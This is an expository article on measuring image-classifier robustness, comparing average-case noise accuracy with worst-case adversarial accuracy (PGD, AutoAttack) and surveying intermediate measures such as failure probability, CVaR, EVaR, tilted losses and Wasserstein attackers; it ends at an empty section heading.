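# Robustness measures between average-case noise and worst-case perturbation

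## Average-case and worst-case robustness

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct when the input changes in ways that should not matter. These changes may be accidental, such as sensor noise, blur or poor light, or designed to cause a mistake. Researchers mostly measure robustness either by changing test inputs at random and recording the classifier's average accuracy, or by searching for the permitted change to each input that does the most damage. The two results can differ by ninety percentage points on the same model, and several groups have proposed measures that fall between them.

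### Two objectives

Most image classifiers are neural networks that give every class a score and predict the class with the highest score. Training requires a finer signal than whether the prediction is right or wrong, so it uses a loss $\ell(h(x), y)$, a number that measures how badly the output of the network $h$ on an input $x$ fits the true label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to make the average loss over the training examples small. Ordinary testing measures the clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly.

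A robustness test also needs a perturbation set and a perturbation distribution. The perturbation set, $\Delta$, contains the changes to an input that the test allows. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes such as horses, ships and trucks. The standard set for CIFAR-10 contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than 8/255 of the brightness scale, which most people would hardly notice. The perturbation distribution, $P$, gives the probabilities with which the tester draws random changes. The simplest choice is the uniform distribution, which makes every change in the set equally likely.

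Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, write the two standard objectives next to each other. The average-case objective is the expected loss under random perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big]\Big]$$

The worst-case objective is the expected maximum loss over the set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\,\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

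Both formulas take the same outer expectation over inputs and their labels, so even the "worst case" is an average over photographs. They differ only in how they treat the neighbourhood around each photograph. Counting mistakes instead of adding up losses leads to random-noise accuracy for the first formula and adversarial accuracy for the second.

### Measuring the average

Average-case robustness is easy to estimate. The tester adds a random perturbation to a test image, checks the model's answer, repeats this many times for every image, and averages the results. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) drew 100 perturbations per image in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. The procedure needs no access to the model's internals, and with enough draws and images the estimate gets arbitrarily close to the true value.

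Besides pixel noise, a tester can apply blur, simulated weather or changes of lighting, which researchers call common corruptions. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, has a separate track for them. As Rice and colleagues point out, most such tests are instances of the average-case formula, even when nobody writes it down. However, somebody has to choose $P$. Averaging over fog, snow and blur in equal parts, for example, amounts to assuming that they are equally common.

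### Measuring the worst case

The maximum loss is much harder to compute than the average. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and the loss is an irregular function of all of them. Testers have to search for the worst allowed change because they cannot check every change and have no formula for the worst one.

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the main tool for both attack and defence. It starts from a random point in the perturbation set. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. Every pixel moves a small fixed step $\alpha$ in its harmful direction. If a pixel has now moved more than 8/255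 from its original value, the algorithm pulls it back to the limit; this is the projection. In symbols, one step is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}_{\Delta}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell(h(x+\delta),y)\big)$$

The search repeats this for a set number of steps, often from several starting points. If any attempt ends in a wrong answer, the image counts as a failure. Adversarial accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly in every attempt.

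To test whether the search finds the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better, but granted that an isolated, higher maximum might exist.

Plain PGD can make a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness figures to PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to search in. On one published model, dividing all the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its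 decisions, was enough to make the attack work again.

Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the model up to 5,000 times per image. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. AutoAttack has since become the usual benchmark, though its designers offered it only as a minimum test.

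A failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, so measured adversarial accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value. *RobustBench* excludes defences that use randomness when classifying because attacks designed for the particular defence frequently break them, as Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*. One recent defence applies random transformations to an image at several resolutions and pools the results. Its designers reported 72% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 using AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a stronger attack, built for that model, that reduced the figure to 11%. Accuracy under random noise is not open to this kind of revision once the tester has fixed the distribution and drawn enough samples.

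### Training for each

Corruption training optimizes the average-case objective directly. It applies a random perturbation to each training example, computes the loss on the changed image and updates the weights as usual. Robey and colleagues trace the idea to work from 1992. The method adds almost no computation to ordinary training and is now routine under the name of data augmentation, with random crops, colour shifts and many kinds of noise.

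Adversarial training targets the worst-case objective. In each round, the inner part runs an attack such as PGD against the current network to produce the most damaging version of each training image it can find. The outer part then updates the weights to lower the loss on those images. The attack runs again after each update because the earlier perturbations may no longer fool the changed network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

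Robust models are also less accurate on unperturbed images, which papers on new defences rarely show. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the CIFAR-10 models on *RobustBench* with ordinary networks of the same design, or of a closely related design where nobody had published an ordinary figure for the same one. The robust models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images. With exact matches only, the gap was similar, at 7.92 points.

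### How far apart the two measures are

Robey and colleagues tested a standard network, trained without any defence, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 94.38% on clean images, 91.31% under uniform random noise within the 8/255 limit, and 1.25% under PGD, which searches for harmful changes within the same limit. A second network, trained on random noise, did no better under PGD, with an accuracy of 1.08%.

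These figures date from 2022 and describe undefended and noise-trained networks. Adversarial training changes the last number greatly, and the record has risen slowly. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against their strongest PGD attack in 2017. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% under AutoAttack with a network trained on 300 million synthetic images. The same year, in *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues raised the best score from 73.71% to 75.28% by editing a network after training to block small deviations of its internal features from their average.

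That model still stood first in July 2026, when Bunzel surveyed the 98 CIFAR-10 entries on *RobustBench* for the 8/255 limit. It misclassifies about one attacked image in four, and its clean accuracy is 93.6%, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The entries average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% under AutoAttack. Newer methods have not passed the record under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues report 72.03% for their best network and list 71.31% for a strong model from 2025, although their network has a higher clean accuracy (95.13%) than the record holder. Small networks remain far behind. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reports 50.45% for a ResNet-18 trained with a fast form of adversarial training.

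Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, explained why random and worst-case perturbations differ so much for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. The shortest harmful perturbation points straight at the boundary. A random direction in $d$ dimensions is almost perpendicular to that path, and only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length brings the input any closer to the boundary. Random noise must therefore be larger by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ to do the same harm. With 3,072 pixel values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. The exact number is unreliable for neural networks because they are not linear, but the experiments of Fawzi and colleagues on more complex classifiers showed the same pattern.

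They also built a toy example in which the task is to tell images of a vertical line from images of a horizontal one, and the images with vertical lines are very slightly brighter all over. A linear classifier can get every image right by adding up the brightness and ignoring the line. Because this cue is so weak, a faint change in brightness flips the classifier's answer, so adversarial accuracy can be zero even though clean accuracy is perfect.

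### The complaint against each extreme

Critics of worst-case robustness object that it may depend on perturbations that almost never occur, since it takes a maximum over perturbations regardless of how likely they are. Robey and colleagues argue that adversarial training therefore overcompensates for a few rare events and loses accuracy elsewhere. Rice and colleagues make the point with regions of "measure zero", sets of perturbations that a random draw has zero probability of landing in. Their clearest example is Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. The worst Gaussian perturbation can be arbitrarily far from the original image, so it makes no sense to require robustness to it.

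The perturbation set may also contain changes that alter what an image shows. In a small human study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people agree with the original label on only about 90% of the images that AutoAttack produces from their best network. In the others, a horse, for example, may no longer look like a horse. The researchers' projections of accuracy under attack level off at about the same figure as networks grow.

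Average-case measures are criticized because small regions of high loss barely change the average. Suppose two models each have 99% accuracy under random noise. The first misclassifies one image in a hundred, whatever the noise, and always classifies the rest correctly. The second misclassifies every image, but only under one perturbation in a hundred. If a camera films a single scene at thirty frames a second, with fresh noise in each frame, the first model will probably never fail on that scene, while the second will fail every three or four seconds on average. Adversarial accuracy is 99% for the first model and zero for the second, but the second would still score zero if only one perturbation in a billion caused an error.

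Rice and colleagues conclude that what people actually want is very likely something in the middle. That depends on what they want it for.

### Reliability and security

One purpose of a robustness measure is to estimate how often a system will fail when perturbations arise by chance, from sources such as weather, lenses and worn sensors. The probability of a perturbation then matters as much as its effect. A harmful change that occurs once in a billion images may be tolerable in a photo album but not in a fleet of cars, though its frequency matters in both cases. That frequency must be measured under the conditions of use, because a perturbation that is rare under uniform pixel noise may not be rare on a wet road at night.

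The other purpose is security against an opponent. Mądry and colleagues, whose examples included face recognition and malware detection, wanted a guarantee that no allowed attack would succeed. An opponent who can compute gradients searches for harmful perturbations rather than drawing them at random, so security depends on whether one exists and whether the opponent can find it, not on how small a part of the set they fill.

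But many opponents cannot see the network's weights and must build their attacks on a substitute model. Against such attacks, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 64%, compared with 46% when the opponent could see the weights. A still weaker opponent, who can only submit a few random variations, succeeds with a probability that depends on how much of the perturbation set is harmful.

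## Ways to define robustness between the two extremes

Several intermediate measures start from the fraction of allowed perturbations that are harmful. Some count an input as robust if this fraction is below a threshold, while others consider the size of the loss as well as the number of errors. A separate group restricts what the adversary can do. Most intermediate measures have a parameter that moves them from roughly the average case towards the worst case.

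### Counting failures

The failure probability of an input $x$ with true label $y$ is the probability that a random perturbation makes the model wrong:

$$p(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim P}\big[\,h(x+\delta)\ \text{predicts a class other than}\ y\,\big]$$

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed a measure of this kind as an alternative to formal verification, which means proving that no input in a region breaks a stated rule. One of their examples was a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from a second aircraft. If a single rule-breaking input exists, the proof fails and engineers don't learn how common such inputs are. If none exists, proving it may take too much computation for a large network. Webb and colleagues argued that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the failure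 probability is below a threshold. A failure probability of exactly zero corresponds to a successful proof.

Failure probability can distinguish between images that both fail an adversarial test. In an example from *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024), a model correctly classifies 99% of one image's neighbourhood but only 1% of another's, so their failure probabilities are 1% and 99%. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) describes a "lazy adversary", who chooses the perturbation set and the distribution but then draws one perturbation at random instead of searching. The failure probability is this adversary's chance of success.

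*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) extends the idea from single inputs to whole networks. But the plain average of $p(x)$ over all inputs is an average-case measure, because one minus that average is the accuracy under random noise. To get an intermediate measure, the tester has to transform $p(x)$ before averaging. Few studies do this. Of the 15 evaluation methods listed in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025), ten estimate the failure probability of individual inputs and only two use a measure that gives extra weight to the worst perturbations.

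The simplest transformation is a pass mark. Robey and colleagues choose a tolerance $\rho$ and count an input as robust if its failure probability is at most $\rho$. The quantile accuracy is the share of inputs that pass:

$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\,p(x)\le\rho\,\big]$$

The two models compared earlier are both 99% accurate under random noise. The model that always fails on the same 1% of images scores 99% at every tolerance below 100%. The model that fails on every image under 1% of perturbations scores 0% at tolerances below 1% and 100% at tolerances of 1% or higher.

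At $\rho=0$, only inputs with a failure probability of zero pass, so $\mathrm{ProbAcc}(0)$ is close to adversarial accuracy. At $\rho=1$, every input passes, so the measure is uninformative and does not equal average-case accuracy. The mean of $\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)$ over all tolerances from 0 to 1 is exactly the average case, accuracy under random noise.

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, put these measures into one formula. They apply a function $\Psi$ to each input's failure probability $p$ and then average over inputs. With $\Psi(p)=p$, the result is the error rate under noise. A step function that jumps from 0 to 1 as $p$ passes $\rho$ gives one minus the quantile accuracy, and moving the step to zero gives the worst case, or nearly so. They also study a ramp, $\Psi(p)=\min(p/\rho,1)$. At a tolerance of $\rho=5\%$, the ramp counts an image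 with a 1% failure probability as a fifth of a failure, whereas the step function counts it as zero. The chance that at least one of $k$ random draws causes a failure, $1-(1-p)^k$, is another such function.

### Which answer counts as right

Definitions of robustness differ in the reference they use to judge a model's answer on a perturbed input. Robey and colleagues use the true label. Han and colleagues, like Zhao, use the model's answer on the unperturbed input, so they measure whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is correct. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, defend using the model's answer because they want robustness to be a separate property from accuracy. They accept that a classifier that gives every input the same label is then perfectly robust.

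A simple bound combines the two properties. If random perturbations never change the true class, accuracy under perturbation is at least the clean accuracy minus the average share of perturbations that change the model's answer. For example, if a model has 94% clean accuracy and an average of 3% of perturbations change its answer, it is at least 91% accurate under perturbation. Tibo and colleagues call the result trivial but noteworthy, and their version also allows for perturbations that change the true class.

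Using the true label can also make a misclassified input count as robust. If a photograph lies in a thin region that the model assigns to the wrong class, the model may still classify nearly all its perturbed copies correctly, which keeps its failure probability below the tolerance $\rho$. Bungert and colleagues give an example with only two data points, in which a classifier gets one wrong but has a probabilistic loss of zero. They fix the definition by counting an input as a failure if its failure probability exceeds $\rho$ or if the model misclassifies the unperturbed input. The formula for $\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)$ above, which follows Robey and colleagues, lacks this correction, so $\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho)$ can exceed the clean accuracy.

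### Quantiles and tail averages of the loss

Counting errors discards information about how wrong the network is. For example, 90% of the perturbations of one image might give a cross-entropy loss of 0.1, 9% a loss of 1, 0.9% a loss of 3 and the remaining 0.1% a loss of 10. The network assigns the correct class a probability of 90% at a loss of 0.1, 37% at a loss of 1, 5% at a loss of 3 and below 0.005% at a loss of 10.

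The mean loss is 0.217 and the maximum is 10. The failure probability depends on the other classes' probabilities when the correct class has 37%. If no other class has more, the prediction is right, so only the losses of 3 and 10 are errors and the failure probability is 1%. If another class has 40%, the failure probability is 10%, even though the losses are the same. The calculations below assume 1%.

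Robey and colleagues extend the tolerance from errors to losses by means of a quantile. It is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$:

$$Q_\rho=\min\big\{u:\ \Pr_{\delta\sim P}\big[\ell(\delta)>u\big]\le\rho\big\}$$

Here $\ell(\delta)$ is short for $\ell(h(x+\delta),y)$. In finance, the quantile is called value at risk. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the quantile is 1 exactly when the failure probability exceeds $\rho$, so it gives the same criterion as the pass mark.

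In the example, the 5% quantile is 1, and it would stay 1 whether the network's loss on the rarest perturbations was 10 or 10,000. The quantile also jumps as the tolerance changes. It is 1 for tolerances from 1% to just under 10%, 3 from 0.1% to just under 1%, and 10 below 0.1%. Two testers who pick tolerances of 1% and 0.9% would therefore report values that differ by a factor of three.

The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), includes what lies beyond the quantile. It is the mean loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of perturbations. A convenient formula, and the one that makes it practical to minimise, is

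$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[\max(\ell(\delta)-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The best $\alpha$ is the quantile, and the second term adds the tail's average excess above it. For $\rho=5\%$ the quantile is 1, the excess averaged across all perturbations is $0.009\times2+0.001\times9=0.027$, and the tail average is $1+0.027/0.05=1.54$. The average of the worst 1% is 3.7. At $\rho=1$ the tail is the whole distribution, so the tail average is the mean. As $\rho$ shrinks to zero, the tail average approaches the largest loss that occurs with positive probability.

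Papers define the CVaR index differently. In the formula above, $\rho$ is the size of the tail, as it is for Bungert and colleagues. Robey and colleagues use the complement, so their $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}$ is the average of the worst 5%. A reader who takes 0.95 as the tail size will mistake this strict test for a lenient one.

The quantile has another defect, which *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods* (2022) describes as a failure of sub-additivity, because the risk of two things together can exceed the sum of their separate risks. Suppose a car carries two classifiers, each wrong under 4% of perturbations, and never under the same ones. At a tolerance of 5%, each has an error quantile of zero. But one or the other is wrong under 8% of perturbations, so the pair has an error quantile of one. A system can therefore fail a quantile test even if each of its components passed that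 test separately. The tail average, taken over the worst 5% of perturbations, is 0.8 errors for each classifier and 1 for the pair, which is below the sum of 1.6.

### Norms and tilted losses

The quantile and the tail average both use a cutoff at $\rho$. The remaining loss measures use every perturbation and give more weight to high losses by raising each loss to a power or putting it in an exponent.

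Rice and colleagues use the $q$-norm of the loss:

$$\|\ell\|_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[\ell(\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

At $q=1$ this is the mean, and as $q$ grows it approaches the maximum. The exponent is unrelated to the norms that limit the size of a perturbation, so any $q$ can be combined with any perturbation set. In the example, the norm is 0.53 at $q=2$ and 5.0 at $q=10$. The perturbations with a loss of 10 make up 0.1% of the distribution. They contribute 5% of the mean, 36% of the sum inside the root at $q=2$, and nearly all of that sum at $q=10$.

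The tilted loss is

$$T_t=\frac{1}{t}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim P}\big[e^{\,t\,\ell(\delta)}\big]$$

It approaches the mean as $t$ falls to zero and the maximum as $t$ grows. In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) used it to average over training examples rather than perturbations of one input, so a positive $t$ gives more weight to examples with high loss. A negative $t$ gives them less weight, which helps if the outliers are mistakes in the data. Their experiments on noisy data used random noise, and they left adversarial robustness to later work. Robey and colleagues apply the formula to perturbations. This is a special case of another loss that Li and colleagues define, which has one tilt within groups and another between them. In this case, each group holds the perturbed copies of one photograph, and there is no tilt between groups.

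At $t=1$ the tilted loss of the example is 3.15. Its gradient is an average of the gradients at each perturbation, weighted in proportion to $e^{t\ell}$, so the perturbations that occur once in a thousand draws receive 94% of the weight.

That reweighting suggests another way of looking at the tilted loss. Imagine an opponent who can replace the distribution $P$ with another distribution $Q$, at a price. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) presents the tilted loss as a worst-case reweighting of this sort. In symbols,

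$$T_t=\max_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim Q}\big[\ell(\delta)\big]-\frac{1}{t}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At $t=1$, the opponent's best choice in the example raises the expected loss to 9.43 and incurs a penalty of 6.28, which leaves 3.15. A larger $t$ reduces the penalty for a given change to the distribution.

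One can also give the opponent a fixed allowance instead of a price. The result is the entropic value at risk (EVaR), which *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods* describes as the worst expected loss over all distributions within a divergence of $\log(1/\rho)$ from the original. It is also a tilted loss with a surcharge, at whichever $t$ makes the total smallest:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\rho=\min_{t>0}\Big\{T_t+\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{\rho}\Big\}$$

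At $\rho=1$ the allowance is zero and EVaR equals the mean. As $\rho$ approaches zero, EVaR rises to the same limit as the tail average. For any $\rho$ in between, EVaR is at least as large as the tail average, and often much larger. In the example, EVaR is 5.47 and the tail average is 1.54 at 5%, and they are 7.56 and 3.7 at 1%.

The difference comes from how each measure limits the reweighting. Averaging over the worst 5% multiplies the probability of any perturbation by at most 20, so the share of the rarest perturbations can rise from 0.1% to 2%. EVaR limits only the total divergence, which lets the opponent raise that share to about half. A 5% EVaR is an upper bound on the tail average, which a tester may find useful, but it does not describe what happens on the worst 5% of perturbations.

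### What moves each number

Changing the rarest perturbations in the example shows how the measures differ. In the middle column of results below, the worst loss is 20 instead of 10. In the last column, it is 10 again but occurs once in 10,000 draws instead of once in 1,000, with the difference in probability added to the harmless perturbations.

| Measure | Original example | Worst loss doubled | Worst loss ten times rarer |
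|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1% | 1% | 0.91% |
| Mean loss | 0.217 | 0.227 | 0.208 |
| 5% quantile | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 1.54 | 1.74 | 1.38 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 3.7 | 4.7 | 2.89 |
| EVaR at 5% | 5.47 | 10.78 | 4.18 |
| $q$-norm, $q=2$ | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| $q$-norm, $q=10$ | 5.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Tilted loss, $t=1$ | 3.15 | 13.09 | 1.29 |
| Maximum | 10 | 20 | 10 |

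The maximum depends only on how bad the worst perturbation is, while the failure probability changes only with how often it occurs. The 5% quantile stays the same in all three cases because everything that changes lies beyond it. Only the tail averages, EVaR, the norms and the tilted loss respond clearly to both kinds of change, but by very different amounts. Doubling the worst loss raises the average of the worst 5% by 13% but more than quadruples the tilted loss.

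That last jump is probably a poor guide to failures in use. On an image with a loss of 10, the network is already confidently wrong, and a loss of 20 leads to the same wrong answer. Cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so a measure that stresses high losses may mostly reflect the network's overconfidence on a few perturbations. This overconfidence would harm a system that acts on the network's confidence, but not one that uses only the predicted class. For the second kind of system, the failure probability and the measures built on it are closer to what users experience.

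### Where the interpolation is imperfect

Strictly speaking, none of these measures reaches the worst case. Robey and colleagues point out that the upper limit of the $q$-norm and the tilted loss is the essential supremum, the smallest number that the loss has zero probability of exceeding. The quantile also equals the essential supremum at $\rho=0$, and the tail average and EVaR approach it as $\rho$ approaches zero. Under a continuous distribution, the essential supremum can be lower than the maximum because it is unaffected by a failure at a single isolated point.

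For ordinary networks, this gap hardly matters in theory. Their class scores change continuously with the input, so if a wrong class clearly has the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score in some small region around that point, and uniform noise has a positive probability of landing there. Tibo and colleagues rely on the same condition to get from "with probability one" to "for every perturbation".

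But a positive probability can be extremely small. If a failure requires each of the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image to fall within a particular tenth of its range, the probability is $10^{-3072}$. The essential supremum still counts that failure, but a test with a tolerance of 1% ignores it, and a tester who estimates any of these measures by random sampling will in practice never find it. So the practical difference between a strict intermediate test and an adversarial one comes mostly from failures with tiny positive probability, rather than from sets of probability zero.

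The lower end has problems too, because the $q$-norm at $q=1$ and the tilted loss at small $t$ lead to the mean loss under perturbation, not to ordinary accuracy on clean inputs. Bungert and colleagues make the same point about the ramp, which does not become the ordinary error rate at any tolerance. Their corrected version adds the errors on unperturbed inputs and does reach the ordinary error rate if the ramp parameter grows without limit.

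In general, no fixed $\rho$ makes the quantile equal the average loss under noise. At $\rho=1/2$ the quantile is the median, which in the example is 0.1, less than half the mean of 0.217. As $\rho$ rises, the quantile approaches the smallest loss. Robey and colleagues say that $\rho=1/2$ recovers the average case when the perturbation distribution is symmetric, as uniform and Gaussian noise are. That is true if the loss changes linearly with the perturbation, but in general the losses must be symmetric too. They seldom are, because a loss cannot fall below zero, while a few perturbations can make it very high. Robey and colleagues consider the mismatch unimportant in practice because the interesting tolerances are close to zero. The tail average avoids the problem because at $\rho=1$ it equals the mean for any distribution.

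### Interpreting $\rho$, $q$ and $t$

Robey and colleagues argue that $\rho$ has a practical meaning which $q$ and $t$ lack. They are largely right, although they are promoting their own measure. An engineer can derive the tolerance $\rho$ from a requirement such as "no more than one frame in a thousand", and can explain it to somebody who doesn't know what a loss function is. If $\mathrm{ProbAcc}(0.01)$ is 90%, then for 90% of images, at most 1% of perturbations cause an error. Even if the other 10% of images always fail, the overall error rate under noise is at most $10\%+0.9\times1\%=10.9\%$.

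The other two parameters can be given a rough meaning for a single input. If the worst loss $M$ occurs with probability $p$, and $q$ or $t$ is large enough for it to dominate, then approximately

$$\|\ell\|_q\approx M\,p^{1/q}\qquad\text{and}\qquad T_t\approx M-\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{p}$$

The $q$-norm thus multiplies a rare loss by a factor less than one. At $q=10$, a loss that occurs once in about a thousand draws counts at half its size. The tilted loss instead subtracts a penalty for rarity, which for the same loss is 6.9 at $t=1$ and 0.69 at $t=10$.

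Of the three parameters, $t$ is the most awkward because its meaning depends on the units of the loss. Computing the cross-entropy with base-2 instead of natural logarithms increases every loss by 44%, so the same $t$ defines a stricter measure. The strictness set by $q$ or $\rho$ doesn't change. For their experiments with positive tilts, Li and colleagues tried eight values of $t$ between 0.1 and 200 and kept the one that worked best on validation data, rather than deriving it from a requirement.

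The practical meaning of $\rho$, $q$ and $t$ still depends on the choice of distribution $P$. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) offers a conservative estimate for when the distribution is unknown.

### An attacker confined to a random subspace

Another approach still looks for the worst perturbation but limits the attacker to randomly chosen directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) call their version semi-random noise in *Robustness of classifiers*. The attacker finds the smallest harmful change that combines only $m$ random directions in the $d$-dimensional input space. With $m=d$ this is the ordinary worst case. With $m=1$ the attacker can only choose how far to move, forwards or backwards, along a single random direction.

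For a linear classifier, the length of the smallest harmful change within the random subspace $S$ is about

$$\|r_S\|\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r\|$$

where $\|r\|$ is the length of the smallest harmful change without any restriction. This extends the earlier result for random noise, which is the case $m=1$: a random subspace of $m$ dimensions contains only about $\sqrt{m/d}$ of the length of the shortest path to the decision boundary, so the attacker must go correspondingly further.

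Because of the square root, optimizing over even a small share of the directions greatly reduces the factor. On a CIFAR-10 image, 31 random directions, 1% of the total, reduce it from about 55 to 10, and a quarter of the directions reduce it to 2. A perturbation ten times the worst-case minimum may still be too faint to see, so Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a classifier with very small worst-case perturbations is also vulnerable to noise that is overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial.

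For neural networks, the formula requires nearly flat decision boundaries, and this condition becomes stricter as $m$ falls because the attacker needs a larger perturbation. The measured distances fit the formula well. At $m=d/100$, averaged over 1,000 images, they were 1.04 times the predicted length for VGG-19, a large network for photographs, and 1.10 times for a small network on CIFAR-10. These were undefended networks of the time, so the test did not cover adversarially trained ones. In a less formal demonstration, the attack could use only shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". A combination of these, too faint to notice, changed a network's answer to "pineapple".

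The parameter $m$ can be interpreted as the number of independent controls an attacker has, but real controls are rarely random directions. Someone who can change a picture's brightness and contrast has two controls, which may be far more or far less harmful than two random directions. The measure is also the length of the smallest harmful change, not a share of inputs or perturbations, so its values do not translate directly into a failure rate.

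### An attacker who moves the whole distribution

The usual adversarial test gives the attacker the same budget for every image. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, study an attacker who has one budget for the entire test set and can divide it up. If image $i$ moves by a distance $d_i$, the rule for $N$ images is

$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon$$

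where $p$ is now an exponent, not a probability. The left-hand side is the cost of this way of moving the images, and the smallest possible cost of turning one distribution into another is their Wasserstein distance. The set of all distributions within $\varepsilon$ of the original is a Wasserstein ball, and the adversarial accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any distribution inside it.

Suppose four images lie 2, 4, 9 and 11 units from the nearest decision boundary, and the budget is 8. The ordinary attacker may move each image by up to 8 units, so it can change the answer on the first two. At $p=2$ the distributional attacker can change all four, because the root mean square of the distances is 7.4. Its short moves on the first two images leave room for moves longer than 8 on the other two. At $p=10$ large moves weigh more in the average, and the attacker can change the first three images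 but not all four. As $p$ goes to infinity only the largest move counts, and the attack becomes the ordinary one.

The parameter therefore leads away from the average case. At a given budget, a Wasserstein attacker with finite $p$ is at least as strong as the ordinary one, and Bai and colleagues call this threat model strictly stronger. It belongs among the alternatives to the standard test, but it lies beyond the worst case and not between the extremes. A small-budget approximation that they derive shows why. With the other exponent $s$ defined by $1/p+1/s=1$, the expected loss under attack is roughly

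$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big]+\varepsilon\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_x\ell\|^{s}\big]\Big)^{1/s}$$

For the ordinary attack, $s$ is 1 and the added term is the budget times the average size of the gradient. For $p=2$, the added term is the budget times the root mean square of the gradient's size, which is at least as large as the average.

The Wasserstein ball also allows perturbations that the tilted loss and EVaR rule out. Those two measures use KL divergence to limit the opponent, who can then reweight the perturbations that occur under $P$ but cannot add new ones. As a result, neither measure can exceed the essential supremum of the loss. A Wasserstein opponent can move inputs to places that $P$ never reaches, so the ball models new conditions better but known noise worse.

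Earlier papers used the Wasserstein ball to motivate training methods but tested the trained networks with ordinary attacks. Bai and colleagues built an attack for the ball itself. It resembles PGD, but the step size for each image depends on the size of the gradient, and the loss keeps the attack from changing an image further once the network misclassifies it. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) extends the division of the budget by splitting each image's probability among several perturbed copies. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Bai, He and colleagues fine-tuned existing robust networks against distributional attacks, which improved their resistance to these attacks without reducing accuracy under ordinary ones. The improvement was smaller for networks already trained on tens of millions of synthetic images.

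## What theory shows about intermediate robustness

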